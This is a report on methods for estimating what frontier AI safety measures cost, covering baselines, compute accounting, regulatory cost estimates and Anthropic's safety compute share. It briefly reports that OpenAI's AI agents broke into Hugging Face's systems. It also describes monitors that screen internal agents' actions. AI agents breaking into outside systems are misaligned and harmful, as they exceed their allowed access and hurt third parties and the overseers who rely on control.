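# How to estimate the cost of frontier AI safety measures

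## What counts as the cost of a safety measure?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The few companies that build them put part of their staff, money and computing capacity into making severe harm less likely, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into another firm's computers. A safety measure is anything a developer does for that purpose, whether by choice or because a rule requires it. Developers and governments need to know what these measures cost before they decide how much of each to require, who should pay and how fast to phase them in. But "cost" can mean several different quantities, and these can easily differ by a factor of two for the same measure.

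### The measures and what they use

Most of the measures appear in the safety policies that developers publish. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, compares twelve of these policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. All twelve contain safeguards on deployed models and some form of oversight. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the learned parameters that would let a thief run the model. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework.

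| Measure | What the developer does | What it mainly uses |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability testing | Checks whether a model could help with weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research | Specialist staff, compute, time before a release |
| Safeguards on deployed models | Trains the model to refuse harmful requests, filters its answers, restricts access | Staff to build them, compute on each request, sales lost to wrongful refusals |
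| Monitoring | Screens what customers and the company's own AI agents do | Compute that grows with use, staff to review alerts |
| Security for model weights | Protects the weights against theft by outsiders and insiders | Security staff, equipment, slower work for researchers |
| Safety research | Studies how to make models controllable and how to detect when they are not | Researchers, compute |
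| Outside audits | Gives independent evaluators access to models, data and processes | Fees, staff time spent on answering questions |
| Delay or limits on training | Postpones a release, or pauses or shrinks a training run | Time, lost or postponed sales |

Compute here means processing capacity, counted in operations or in accelerator-hours (one specialised AI chip running for one hour). Safety measures differ widely in how much compute they use and in how much of their cost is recorded. Monitoring produces a steady bill. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. The company screened every action before the agents carried it out, making more than a billion decisions that month, and blocked about one in 47,000. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude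 drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked the company Hugging Face. A pause like that produces hardly any invoices, because nearly all of its cost is what the delayed models would have earned or done, which has to be estimated.

### The baseline

The cost of a safety measure is the difference between the world with the measure and the baseline, which is the world as it would have been without it.

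cost of the measure = value of resources used with it − value of resources used in the baseline

The cost of a rule depends on the baseline, as an example with invented numbers shows. A new rule requires a developer to run ten suites of dangerous-capability tests a year, which together cost $10 million. If the developer would otherwise run no tests, the rule costs $10 million a year. If the developer already ran six of the suites under its own policy, for $4 million, and would have continued, the rule costs $6 million a year, although the whole testing programme still costs $10 million. The safety gain is also smaller in the second case, because only four suites are new. If an analyst measures the cost against one baseline and the benefit against the other, the resulting ratio is meaningless.

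A baseline is also a forecast, because voluntary policies can change. If the developer had a one-in-four chance of dropping its own tests, the rule's expected cost rises from $6 million to 6 + ¼ × 4 = $7 million. Its expected benefit rises too, because the rule would preserve tests that the developer might otherwise have dropped.

Real baselines are more complicated than this one. Nine of METR's twelve policies specify when or how often the developer will run evaluations, so a testing mandate would add less for those nine companies than for the rest, and less still where state or European rules already require something similar. Regulators in other fields have dealt with this problem for decades. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees federal agencies' cost-benefit analyses, and the 2023 edition of its guidance, *Circular No. A-4*, has a chapter on the baseline.

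### Money spent and value given up

The $6 million in the example is an accounting cost, the money that the developer records as spent. Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of the same resources. For staff, the two may be similar if the salary roughly matches what the person would contribute elsewhere, though it may not for a scarce specialist. For compute, they can differ widely.

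Suppose, again with invented figures, that $4 million of the $6 million pays for staff and $2 million for compute, and that the staff's time is worth what they are paid. If the accelerators would otherwise have been idle, the testing displaces no other work and its opportunity cost is about $4 million, although the developer still records $6 million in its accounts. If the developer can rent replacement capacity at the price it already pays, the opportunity cost is $6 million. If it can't get replacement capacity and customers would have paid $5 million for those hours, the opportunity cost is $9 million.

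Which case applies depends on how scarce compute is, and it has been scarce for at least one large developer. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing says that "customer demand exceeds available compute", according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The company also buys short-term capacity when demand outruns supply, typically at a higher cost per unit. The accelerator-hours it spends on safety are therefore probably worth more than their average purchase price, though the filing does not show how much more.

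### Three uses for the same compute

Safety work displaces other uses of a developer's accelerators, which fall into two broad categories. One is serving customers, which takes inference, or running a trained model. The other is capability research, which covers training new models and the experiments meant to make them more capable. Safety compute is the third category, and it goes to safety research, testing, monitoring and safeguards. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, builds an economic model on nearly the same division, though his third category includes only safety research. He asks whether extra safety work should take its compute from customers or from capability research, and the answer depends on what each would lose.

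Outsiders cannot tell from Anthropic's accounts how much of its compute spending goes to safety. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Tom's Hardware divides the company's $8.95 billion bill for the first half of 2026 into $2.38 billion for serving paying customers, at most $640 million for free access, and at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, sorts companies' spending into research compute, other compute, staff and the rest. Neither breakdown lists safety separately, and Anthropic treats compute as a single resource shared by all its workloads.

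Even an insider has to decide which work counts as safety, because many experiments also serve capability. A model that follows instructions more reliably, for example, is safer and also sells better. When Anthropic measured its own research compute in July 2026, it counted work as capability if it advanced safety and capability equally, and it called the resulting safety share conservative. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also favor counting unclear cases as capability, but for a different reason. They want a definition that a regulator could use to restrict capability research. Companies under such a restriction would gain by relabelling their work, so Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capability than miss capability work.

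That convention makes safety look cheap because it assigns none of the cost of shared work to safety. This is correct if the baseline already includes the work, as when a developer would have run an experiment anyway to improve its product. But if the safety purpose was what led the developer to run the experiment, part of its cost is a safety cost.

The split also matters for policy because several proposals would move compute from one use to another. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, suggests setting risk thresholds for automated AI research. Past a threshold, incentives would move compute and staff from the risky work to either customer use and new applications or research that makes the automation safer. Both options take compute from the same work, but society gets different benefits from them.

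### Total, average and marginal; one-off and recurring

Total cost is the cost of the whole measure, average cost is the total divided by the number of units, and marginal cost is the cost of one more unit. In the invented example, the ten suites cost $1 million each on average, but the developer presumably ran the cheapest ones first. The seventh suite costs $0.8 million, the eighth $1.2 million, the ninth $1.5 million, and the tenth, which needs outside biologists and a laboratory, $2.5 million. These four add up to the $6 million above. Someone deciding whether to require a tenth suite should use its marginal cost of $2.5 million, because the average badly understates what that suite would cost.

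There is some theoretical reason to expect marginal cost to exceed average cost in AI safety generally. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model safety as

s = A · X^α · p^(−θ)

where s is the odds that a developer causes no disaster, X the compute it puts into safety, p the performance of its system, and A, α and θ are constants. In one illustration they set α to one half, so that safety grows with the square root of compute. Hold performance fixed and solve for X, and the compute needed comes out proportional to s². Doubling the odds of safety then takes four times the compute, and the marginal cost of safety is always twice the average cost. With θ above zero, a more capable system also needs more compute to stay equally safe. The authors chose these values to illustrate the model and did not measure them; they point to some evidence that safety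 scores on certain benchmarks follow a power law in compute, and note that far less research exists on this than on performance.

The same paper uses "safety tax", also known as the alignment tax, for the extra cost of a system with a safeguard over an equivalent system without it. Jensen and colleagues follow earlier usage in calling this a marginal cost. But it compares two whole systems, so it measures the cost of a complete safeguard and is little use for estimating what a slightly stronger one would cost.

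Costs can also be divided into one-off costs, such as building a filter or a secure facility, and recurring costs, which continue for as long as the measure runs. If $1.5 million of the $6 million in the example goes on test environments that last three years, the rule costs $6 million in the first year and $4.5 million in each of the next two, or $5 million a year on average, ignoring interest. Quoting the first-year figure as the annual cost would overstate the average by a fifth. For monitoring, the first-year figure can be too low, because the cost rises as the system handles more traffic.

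### Whose cost?

The private cost of a safety measure is the developer's loss, while the social cost is the net loss to everyone, including the developer. If a measure delays a release by a month, the developer loses a month of sales. If its customers buy from a rival meanwhile, the rival gains much of what the developer lost, and society loses only the amount by which the substitute is worse or more expensive to provide. In other cases, the social cost is larger than the private cost. When a filter refuses a biologist's harmless question, she is worse off, but the developer loses nothing unless she cancels her subscription. Gan counts this kind of loss to users, comparing ways of funding safety research by the services that customers give up.

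A fine, tax or subsidy moves money from one party to another without using up resources. Economists call this a transfer. A resource cost, by contrast, consumes labour, equipment or time that could have been used elsewhere. Equitable Growth's policy brief *Proposed update to federal cost-benefit analysis guidelines* (2023) cites a US rule whose "benefits" were higher wages that employers paid to employees. The regulatory analysis treated those wages as transfers and reported them separately from benefits and costs.

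Frontier AI safety measures can also involve transfers. If a regulator capped total compute and let developers trade allowances under the cap, the price of an allowance would be a cost to the buyer but a transfer overall, because the seller would receive the same sum. The resource cost would come from the computing that the cap prevented. (Under certain conditions, the allowance price still measures the marginal cost of safety, as discussed later.) An auditor's fee is mostly a resource cost, since it pays for skilled people's time, but any part that is pure profit is a transfer. Transfers still matter a good deal to whoever pays them, so a full account includes them on a separate line.

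### Who asks for the figure

A developer deciding how to use its next thousand accelerator-hours needs to know its private marginal opportunity cost. In the example, this is the value of what the compute and the biologists would have produced without the tenth suite.

Regulators need the social cost of a rule across all the developers it covers, measured against existing law and practice. *Guidance Is Not Enough* (Robinson) explains that US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993. Legislators want that figure too, but they also need to know who pays, so they have to count the transfers that social cost leaves out. A rule that costs the industry little in total may still be a heavy burden on its smallest developer.

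Funders of safety work, such as foundations and government research programmes, start from a cash budget. Their main risk is using the wrong baseline. If a funder pays $4 million for the six suites that the developer would have run anyway, it has bought no additional testing.

### What an estimate has to state

To use a cost figure, other people need to know the measure, the level of safety it reaches, the baseline, who pays, the period, the unit and the range.

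The safety level is probably the easiest to leave out. A regulator can learn little from "Monitoring costs 2 percent of compute" (an invented figure) without knowing what share of dangerous actions the monitor catches, because a monitor that catches nothing can cost almost nothing. The unit also needs care. Compute has an advantage over money because outsiders can check it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". But an hour on this year's chip does more than an hour on an older one. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) therefore proposes that companies log the chip type along with the hours, so that an auditor can weight them. The range should reflect uncertainty about the baseline and the value of displaced compute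 as well as about prices, since the first two uncertainties will often be larger.

A complete statement for the invented developer would be: "Raising dangerous-capability testing from six suites a year to ten, to cover four more kinds of threat, costs the developer $6 million to $9 million more in the first year than continuing its present policy. The low end applies if the developer can rent replacement compute at its usual price, and the high end applies if the tests displace paying customers."

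## How is an estimate built up from staff, compute and time?

A statement like that one usually comes from bottom-up costing. The analyst breaks the measure into tasks, counts what each task uses, and multiplies each quantity by a price:

cost of the measure = Σ (units used with it − units used in the baseline) × price per unit

The sum covers every kind of input, such as staff-hours, accelerator-hours, outside contracts and weeks of delay. An analyst would normally work in this order:

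1. List the tasks the measure requires, including dull ones such as keeping records and answering an auditor's questions.
2. Count the units of each input that each task uses.
3. Price each unit. A staff-hour costs more than the salary, because the employer also pays for benefits, equipment and management.
4. Separate one-off items from recurring ones, and spread the one-off items over the years or model releases they serve.
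5. Subtract the units that the developer would have used anyway.
6. Repeat the calculation with low and high values for each input, and report the range.

An estimate needs separate rows for staff time and calendar time. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed compliance framework for Canada, draws on figures from 15 public and private organisations, none of them a frontier developer. Assessing one AI system for several jurisdictions took them 12 to 16 weeks but only 192 to 256 person-hours, or about two working days a week. The staff cost is the salary for those hours. The calendar time adds no cost if the organisation was busy with other preparations anyway, but it could add a lot if it delayed a product.

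Real unit counts for frontier AI are hard to find, but there is one for an outside investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only external inquiry. That makes 18 researcher-days, or $54,000 at the $3,000 a day that The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) assumed for outside experts. A fuller audit would cost more, since these researchers had only seven agreed questions to answer and could not query the main model involved. The price of an audit also depends on access. In experiments on small classifiers and four language models, Goyal and colleagues found that auditors could sometimes make up for limited access with more data or compute, but that access was decisive for detecting manipulated answers.

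### A testing programme with invented numbers

Suppose a new rule requires a developer to test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release and to hire outside evaluators to repeat part of the work. The developer releases two models a year, and its test environments last three years, so it spreads their cost over six releases. It already does half of the internal testing voluntarily, which delays each release by a week. The rule would increase the delay to two weeks. Every figure in this table is invented.

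| Item, per release | Units | Price per unit | Full cost | Done anyway | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building tests (one-sixth share) | 2,000 staff-hours | $200 | $0.4m | $0.2m | $0.2m |
| Running tests and studying results | 5,000 staff-hours | $200 | $1.0m | $0.5m | $0.5m |
| Compute for the tests | 400,000 accelerator-hours | $3 | $1.2m | $0.6m | $0.6m |
| Outside evaluators | 2 contracts | $300,000 | $0.6m | none | $0.6m |
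| Documentation | 1,000 staff-hours | $200 | $0.2m | $0.1m | $0.1m |
| Delay | 2 weeks | $5m | $10.0m | $5.0m | $5.0m |
| **Total** | | | **$13.4m** | **$6.4m** | **$7.0m** |

The rule therefore costs $7.0 million per release on average. It costs $8.0 million for the first release, because that figure includes the whole cost of building the tests, and $6.8 million for each of the next five.

The $5 million in the delay row is lost profit. Lost revenue would overstate the cost, because the developer doesn't have to pay to serve customers during a week without sales, and some customers buy a week later. The figure also applies only if nothing else holds up the release. If the developer needed the second week anyway to prepare its servers, the extra delay would cost nothing.

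In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) make the same subtraction for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. They expect every developer to pay for the documentation, but only those who do not already manage risk to a high standard to pay extra for risk management.

Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

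| Input (central value) | Low | High | Extra cost per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weeks of delay (1) | 0 | 3 | $2.0m to $17.0m |
| Lost profit per week ($5m) | $2m | $15m | $4.0m to $17.0m |
| Work done anyway (about half) | everything except the outside contracts | nothing | $0.6m to $13.4m |
| Extra accelerator-hours (200,000) | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | $6.7m to $9.4m |
| Price per accelerator-hour ($3) | $2 | $9 | $6.8m to $8.2m |
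| Extra staff cost ($0.8m) | half | double | $6.6m to $7.8m |
| Price per outside contract ($300,000) | $150,000 | $600,000 | $6.7m to $7.6m |

The total depends mostly on delay and the baseline. Staff cost, usually the easiest input to document, has little effect on it. An analyst with one more week could improve this estimate most by finding out whether testing actually delays releases and what the developer would do without the rule.

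Changing one input at a time can miss the effect of changing several together, because quantities and prices multiply. A million extra accelerator-hours at $9 each would cost $9 million, more than the central figure for delay. Adding up every high value would overstate the likely cost, since the inputs are unlikely to all be high at once. A better method is to draw each input at random from its range many times, drawing related inputs jointly, and look at the spread of totals. For example, when compute is scarce, an accelerator-hour costs more and the developer may also have fewer hours available for tests.

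### Which compute to count

Whoever fills in the compute row has to decide which hours to count. Most published rules for counting compute are meant to determine whether a model is large enough for a law to cover it, not which hours belong in a cost estimate. The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations for its strictest duties on general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 sets one of 10^26.

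The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, which is the industry's proposal, leaves out discarded versions of a model and calculations that a developer repeats only to save memory. It also accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) responds that exclusions like these would create loopholes, and the first of its seven principles is to count all the compute that a project uses. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) take a position between the two and allow estimates to be off by 30 percent. An error of that size in the compute row often matters little for costing. In the invented example, it would change the total by less than $0.2 million.

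Legal thresholds count operations, while developers pay for hours. The European Commission converts between them with

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the number of operations, N the number of chips, L the time they run, H each chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed it achieves. One of the Commission's examples is a model that took 370,000 chip-hours at a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At half of peak speed, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At a quarter of peak speed, the same number of operations would take 740,000 hours and cost twice as much. A cost estimate should therefore start from hours where the developer has logged them.

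A cost estimate should include failed runs and discarded branches, because a test run that crashes has still used its hours. If a fifth of all hours go on failed runs, the developer needs 500,000 hours to get 400,000 useful ones. Calculations repeated to save memory should be counted too. There is some case for leaving out discarded branches when estimating how capable the final model is, since they add little to it.

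Developers often use one model to generate synthetic training data for another. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps ten, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. The same approach works for cost estimates, for instance when a developer generates thousands of dangerous requests to train a filter.

A developer may build a cheap monitor by distillation, which means training a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists three uses of compute in distillation: training the teacher, running it to produce the outputs that the student learns from, and training the student. Current policies typically count only the student's training. A safety estimate should also include the compute used to produce the teacher's outputs, but it should include the teacher's training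 only if the developer would not have trained the teacher otherwise.

Reuse also affects how many companies have to comply. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model can take on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes counting fine-tuning compute towards a threshold once it passes 15 percent of the original, which would require more companies to comply.

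**Shared infrastructure.** Accelerators need networking equipment, buildings and power. The Future Society assumed that chips make up 70 percent of hardware spending, so an estimate based on chip prices alone would miss the other 30 percent. For a single round of tests, it may be right to leave out shared equipment, because the developer would have it anyway. If a permanent programme makes the developer build a larger cluster, the estimate should include the programme's share of the infrastructure cost. It should also include hours that the developer reserves for testing but leaves idle, if nobody else could have used them.

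Safety testing falls outside the legal counts. The Commission excludes evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* excludes work done only to reduce risks to society. These exclusions keep developers from crossing a threshold because they did more testing. But a record kept for the threshold can then leave out the hours needed for a cost estimate. *Practical Principles* also calls for itemised reports, which would solve this if they listed the excluded hours separately.

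### Estimates for the EU AI Act

In December 2023, The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, used bottom-up costing to estimate the cost of Article 28b in the European Parliament's draft of the EU AI Act, then the strictest proposal for general-purpose models. For internal evaluation, it assumed five extra full-time staff for three months per model. Three would earn €200,000 a year and two would earn €424,906, the highest salary it found advertised for such work. It lengthened the evaluation by a third for each tenfold increase in training compute.

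The estimate for external evaluation was the sum of expert fees, the developer's staff time and a €30,000 flat fee, multiplied by the expected number of attempts, which ranged from 1.1 for a model trained with 10^24 operations to 1.9 for one trained with 10^26. The estimates for documentation and a quality management system used figures from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which covered the costs for high-risk AI systems rather than general-purpose models.

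| Training compute (operations) | Internal evaluation | External evaluation | Documentation and quality system | Total | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.82m | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €0.98m | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41m | 0.07% |

Some of the assumptions affect the total less than they seem to. The memo gives the largest models a 90 percent chance of failing the first external evaluation, but no chance of failing the second. If they had a 90 percent chance of failing each attempt, they would need ten attempts on average, and external evaluation would cost about €2.2 million. The total would still be less than 0.2 percent of investment.

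The percentage depends much more on what counts as "investment". The memo compares compliance costs with the nearly €2 billion needed to buy a whole computing cluster and staff the project for a 10^26 model, arguing that capital is the bottleneck for leading developers. But a cluster can also train later models. *Defending Compute Thresholds* puts the cost of training a 10^26 model at about $100 million. The same compliance bill would be about 1.5 percent of that, roughly twenty times the memo's share.

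The memo's largest omission is probably the cost of delay. It assumes more than five months of internal evaluation for a 10^26 model but counts only the salaries. At the invented $5 million a week used above, delaying the release for all of that time would cost more than $100 million. The real delay would be far shorter, because developers can do much of this testing while they finish a model, but even one week would cost more than everything in the memo's estimate. The memo also leaves out the compute for running the tests.

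The law the EU adopted differs from Article 28b. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which is presumed for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Signatories to the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, are expected to produce a safety framework, a report on each such model and, in many cases, an independent external evaluation. The memo therefore covers much of the evaluation and paperwork but not the cost of protecting model weights or running an incident-reporting system. The models in its 10^24 row mostly fall outside the systemic-risk rules.

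An industry-wide estimate multiplies the cost per model by the number of models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will have passed the 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. At the memo's €0.98 million per model, the cumulative cost would be roughly €100 million to €300 million. This probably counts some costs more than once, since one quality management system can serve all of a company's models. The estimate also depends on the reporting rule. Under the Frontier Model Forum's proposal, a developer would report only the best variant of each foundation model in a fixed period, such as six months.

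*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that complying with the Act costs up to €400,000 for some types of system and up to 17 percent of a system's total expense. These estimates are compatible with the memo's much smaller percentages because a fixed cost is a larger share of a small project's budget. €400,000 is 17 percent of a €2.4 million system and 0.02 percent of a €2 billion one.

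### Estimates for California and New York

California's official estimates cover what SB 53 costs the state. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reports that the Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. It also puts the cost of planning a public computing cluster at an estimated $2.5 million. These figures belong in the social cost of the law, but the analysis does not estimate what developers would pay.

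The figures also describe an earlier version of the bill, which sent incident reports to the Attorney General and required yearly audits from 2030. The September version sent the reports to the Office of Emergency Services and no longer included the audits among its main provisions. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the legislature's analysis of that version, still repeats the August figures. It also quotes supporters, who called the requirements minimal compared with what companies already did voluntarily, and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, which called them a heavy administrative burden, but neither side gave a figure.

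New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and much of the work for it will overlap with the work for California's law. The two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For a developer already covered in California, the extra cost comes mainly from New York's additional requirements, such as reporting incidents to a second state. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so an estimate made before those rules exist needs a wide range. Some work is still duplicated even where requirements overlap. The Canadian organisations in *SCITUS* kept three to five sets of documents whose content overlapped by 60 to 70 percent, because each jurisdiction wanted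 a different structure and terminology.

### Omissions and self-interested figures

Bottom-up costing tends to miss some costs because any loss the analyst forgets to list counts as zero. The most likely omissions are lost sales and the opportunity cost of displaced compute. Invoices show only the purchase price of that compute. The analyst can add rows for both omissions, as the example does for delay, but must get the values from other methods, such as measuring how a safeguard affects performance.

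The people who know the quantities often have an interest in the result. A developer facing a new rule gains if regulators believe the rule is expensive. In California, the Department of Justice supplied its own staffing estimate while asking for the money to pay for it. The Future Society interviewed experts at AI companies and evaluation organisations, and used its low figures to argue for stricter requirements. Even the compute thresholds that decide which models a law covers rest entirely on developers' own reports, as *FLOP around and find out* points out. (How past regulatory forecasts compared with outcomes is discussed later.)

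An analyst can reduce this problem by asking for quantities and prices separately. A developer can easily inflate a single total, such as "$20 million for testing" (an invented figure). Staff-hours, accelerator-hours and weeks of delay would be harder to inflate, because an auditor can compare them with timesheets, cluster logs and release schedules, and with what other developers report for similar tests.

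## What do developers' own figures show?

Top-down estimation skips the list of tasks. The analyst takes a developer's total spending and multiplies it by the share that goes to safety:

safety spending = total spending × safety share

Estimating the cost of safety measures from a developer's own figures requires a share and a total that cover the same work over the same period. Anthropic has published a share in one document and totals in another, but the two cover only roughly the same work and period.

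### Anthropic's safety share

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that about 6 percent of the compute the company used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety. This included work on alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside it) and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Reuters reported that the safety share was 12 percent for research that AI itself carried out.

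The 12 percent describes part of the same compute, so adding it to the 6 percent would count some work twice. Let a be the fraction of research compute that AI-driven work uses, and s the safety share of all other research compute. Then

6% = 12% × a + s × (1 − a)

If AI-driven work uses a quarter of research compute, safety work uses 4 percent of the rest. Since that share can't be negative, AI-driven work can use at most about half of research compute, allowing for rounding.

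For now, these shares depend on how Anthropic classifies its own work. The company plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to internal data so they can monitor measurements like these. It also expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together.

### Anthropic's accounts

The totals come from Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing. The company submitted a confidential draft in June 2026, published the filing on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic gave no figure for spending on safety research in the draft, but said that this research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. The main cost categories in the public version are serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing, so an analyst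 has to look for safety spending within them.

In this table, the total and the cost of serving paying customers come from the filing, and the other two rows are estimates by Tom's Hardware.

| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33bn | $8.95bn |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02bn | $2.38bn |
| Free access, at most | $0.12bn | $0.64bn |
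| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20bn | $5.93bn |

The last row is the total minus the two rows above it. It grew from about half of all compute spending to about two-thirds in a year.

The November amendment adds third-quarter figures. Compute and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion over the first nine months of 2026, out of operating expenses of $34.5 billion, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) puts the increase from the same months of 2025 at 329 percent. Subtracting the first-half figure leaves about $9.9 billion for the third quarter, more than for the entire first half.

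### From a share to a sum of money

Six percent of $5.93 billion is about $360 million for the half-year, which is about $14 million a week or $0.7 billion a year. But the sample week fell in the third quarter, when Anthropic was spending about twice as fast. If two-thirds of that quarter's compute also went to training, research and internal use, 6 percent is about $30 million a week, or $1.6 billion a year. The true figure for mid-July is probably between the two estimates, since spending was still rising.

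The estimate may be too high because the $5.93 billion includes Anthropic's internal use of its own models. Some of that use, such as a lawyer asking Claude to summarise a contract, may not count as AI research.

Other omissions make the estimate too low. Filters that screen customers' requests run while the model is serving customers, so their compute is probably counted as a serving cost and left out of any share of research compute. If filters took 3 percent of the compute for paying customers (an invented figure), they would add about $70 million to the half-year's $360 million. Screening the company's internal agents could count as either research or serving. The sample log that Dean and Larsen propose for developers lists monitoring as a separate workload type, with an entry for a misuse classifier. An analyst could use a log like that to add the missing hours.

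A compute share is also a poor guide to staff costs. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. If 300 of them worked on safety at a full cost of $1 million each per year (both figures are invented), they would add $300 million a year to the cost of compute.

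*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking capital's share of AI research spending and whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. If developers reported capital's share separately for safety research, an analyst could estimate total spending on safety research from spending on safety compute.

### Deciding what counts as safety

The effect of Anthropic's decision to count shared work as capability depends on how much shared work there is. Suppose that out of every 100 accelerator-hours of research, 6 serve mainly safety, 10 serve both purposes equally and 84 serve mainly capability (the last two numbers are invented). For the same spending on the same experiments, Anthropic's rule gives a safety share of 6 percent, splitting the shared work evenly gives 11 percent, and counting all of it as safety gives 16 percent.

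A more precise definition would only partly help. Westover and Sheffield think the boundary is too fuzzy for any classification to capture exactly which work makes models more capable, so they settle for rules that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That is sensible if the aim is to slow down training, but it would be a mistake in a cost estimate, because well-paid researchers running small experiments can still be expensive.

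How a developer sorts its work may also depend on who will read the result. In a filing for investors, a company has reason to make safety look affordable. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. In a post about slowing down AI development, the same company has reason to show a substantial safety effort. Anthropic's cautious treatment of shared work goes against that incentive, which is some evidence that it did not inflate the 6 percent. The incentive to relabel work as safety would be much stronger if regulators set a minimum safety share (proposals for this come later).

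Auditing can reduce the problem, but perhaps not enough to measure safety compute. Dean and Larsen consider basic logging too weak to verify a slowdown when companies have an incentive to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent with additional measures. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error is larger than Anthropic's entire safety research, which uses about 4 percent of its total compute (6 percent of two-thirds). The same error would be tolerable for capability research, which uses a large part of a developer's compute.

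### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

OpenAI made a much larger promise in July 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It pledged the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years.

The words "up to that point" tie the pledge to a fixed amount of compute, so its share of the company's total shrinks as the total grows. If OpenAI's capacity tripled every year (an invented rate), a fifth of the 2023 capacity would be about 7 percent of the total after one year, 2 percent after two years and less than 1 percent after three. The wording also does not specify whether the team would get a fifth of the machines for the whole four years or a fixed number of accelerator-hours to use over that time, which would be a smaller commitment.

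In May 2024, Fortune cited people familiar with the team's work who said that OpenAI had never delivered the promised compute and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team.

An analyst who treated the pledge as spending would therefore have badly overstated the cost. OpenAI promised one team 20 percent of all the compute it held on one date, while Anthropic's 6 percent is the share of its research compute that went to all its safety research in one week. The two figures therefore don't show that OpenAI once planned to do three times as much as Anthropic.

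### Counting papers

Outsiders can count a developer's safety papers even if it publishes nothing about its compute. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) collects the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 and sorts them by research approach. This is a reasonable way to see which problems the companies work on in public and which they neglect.

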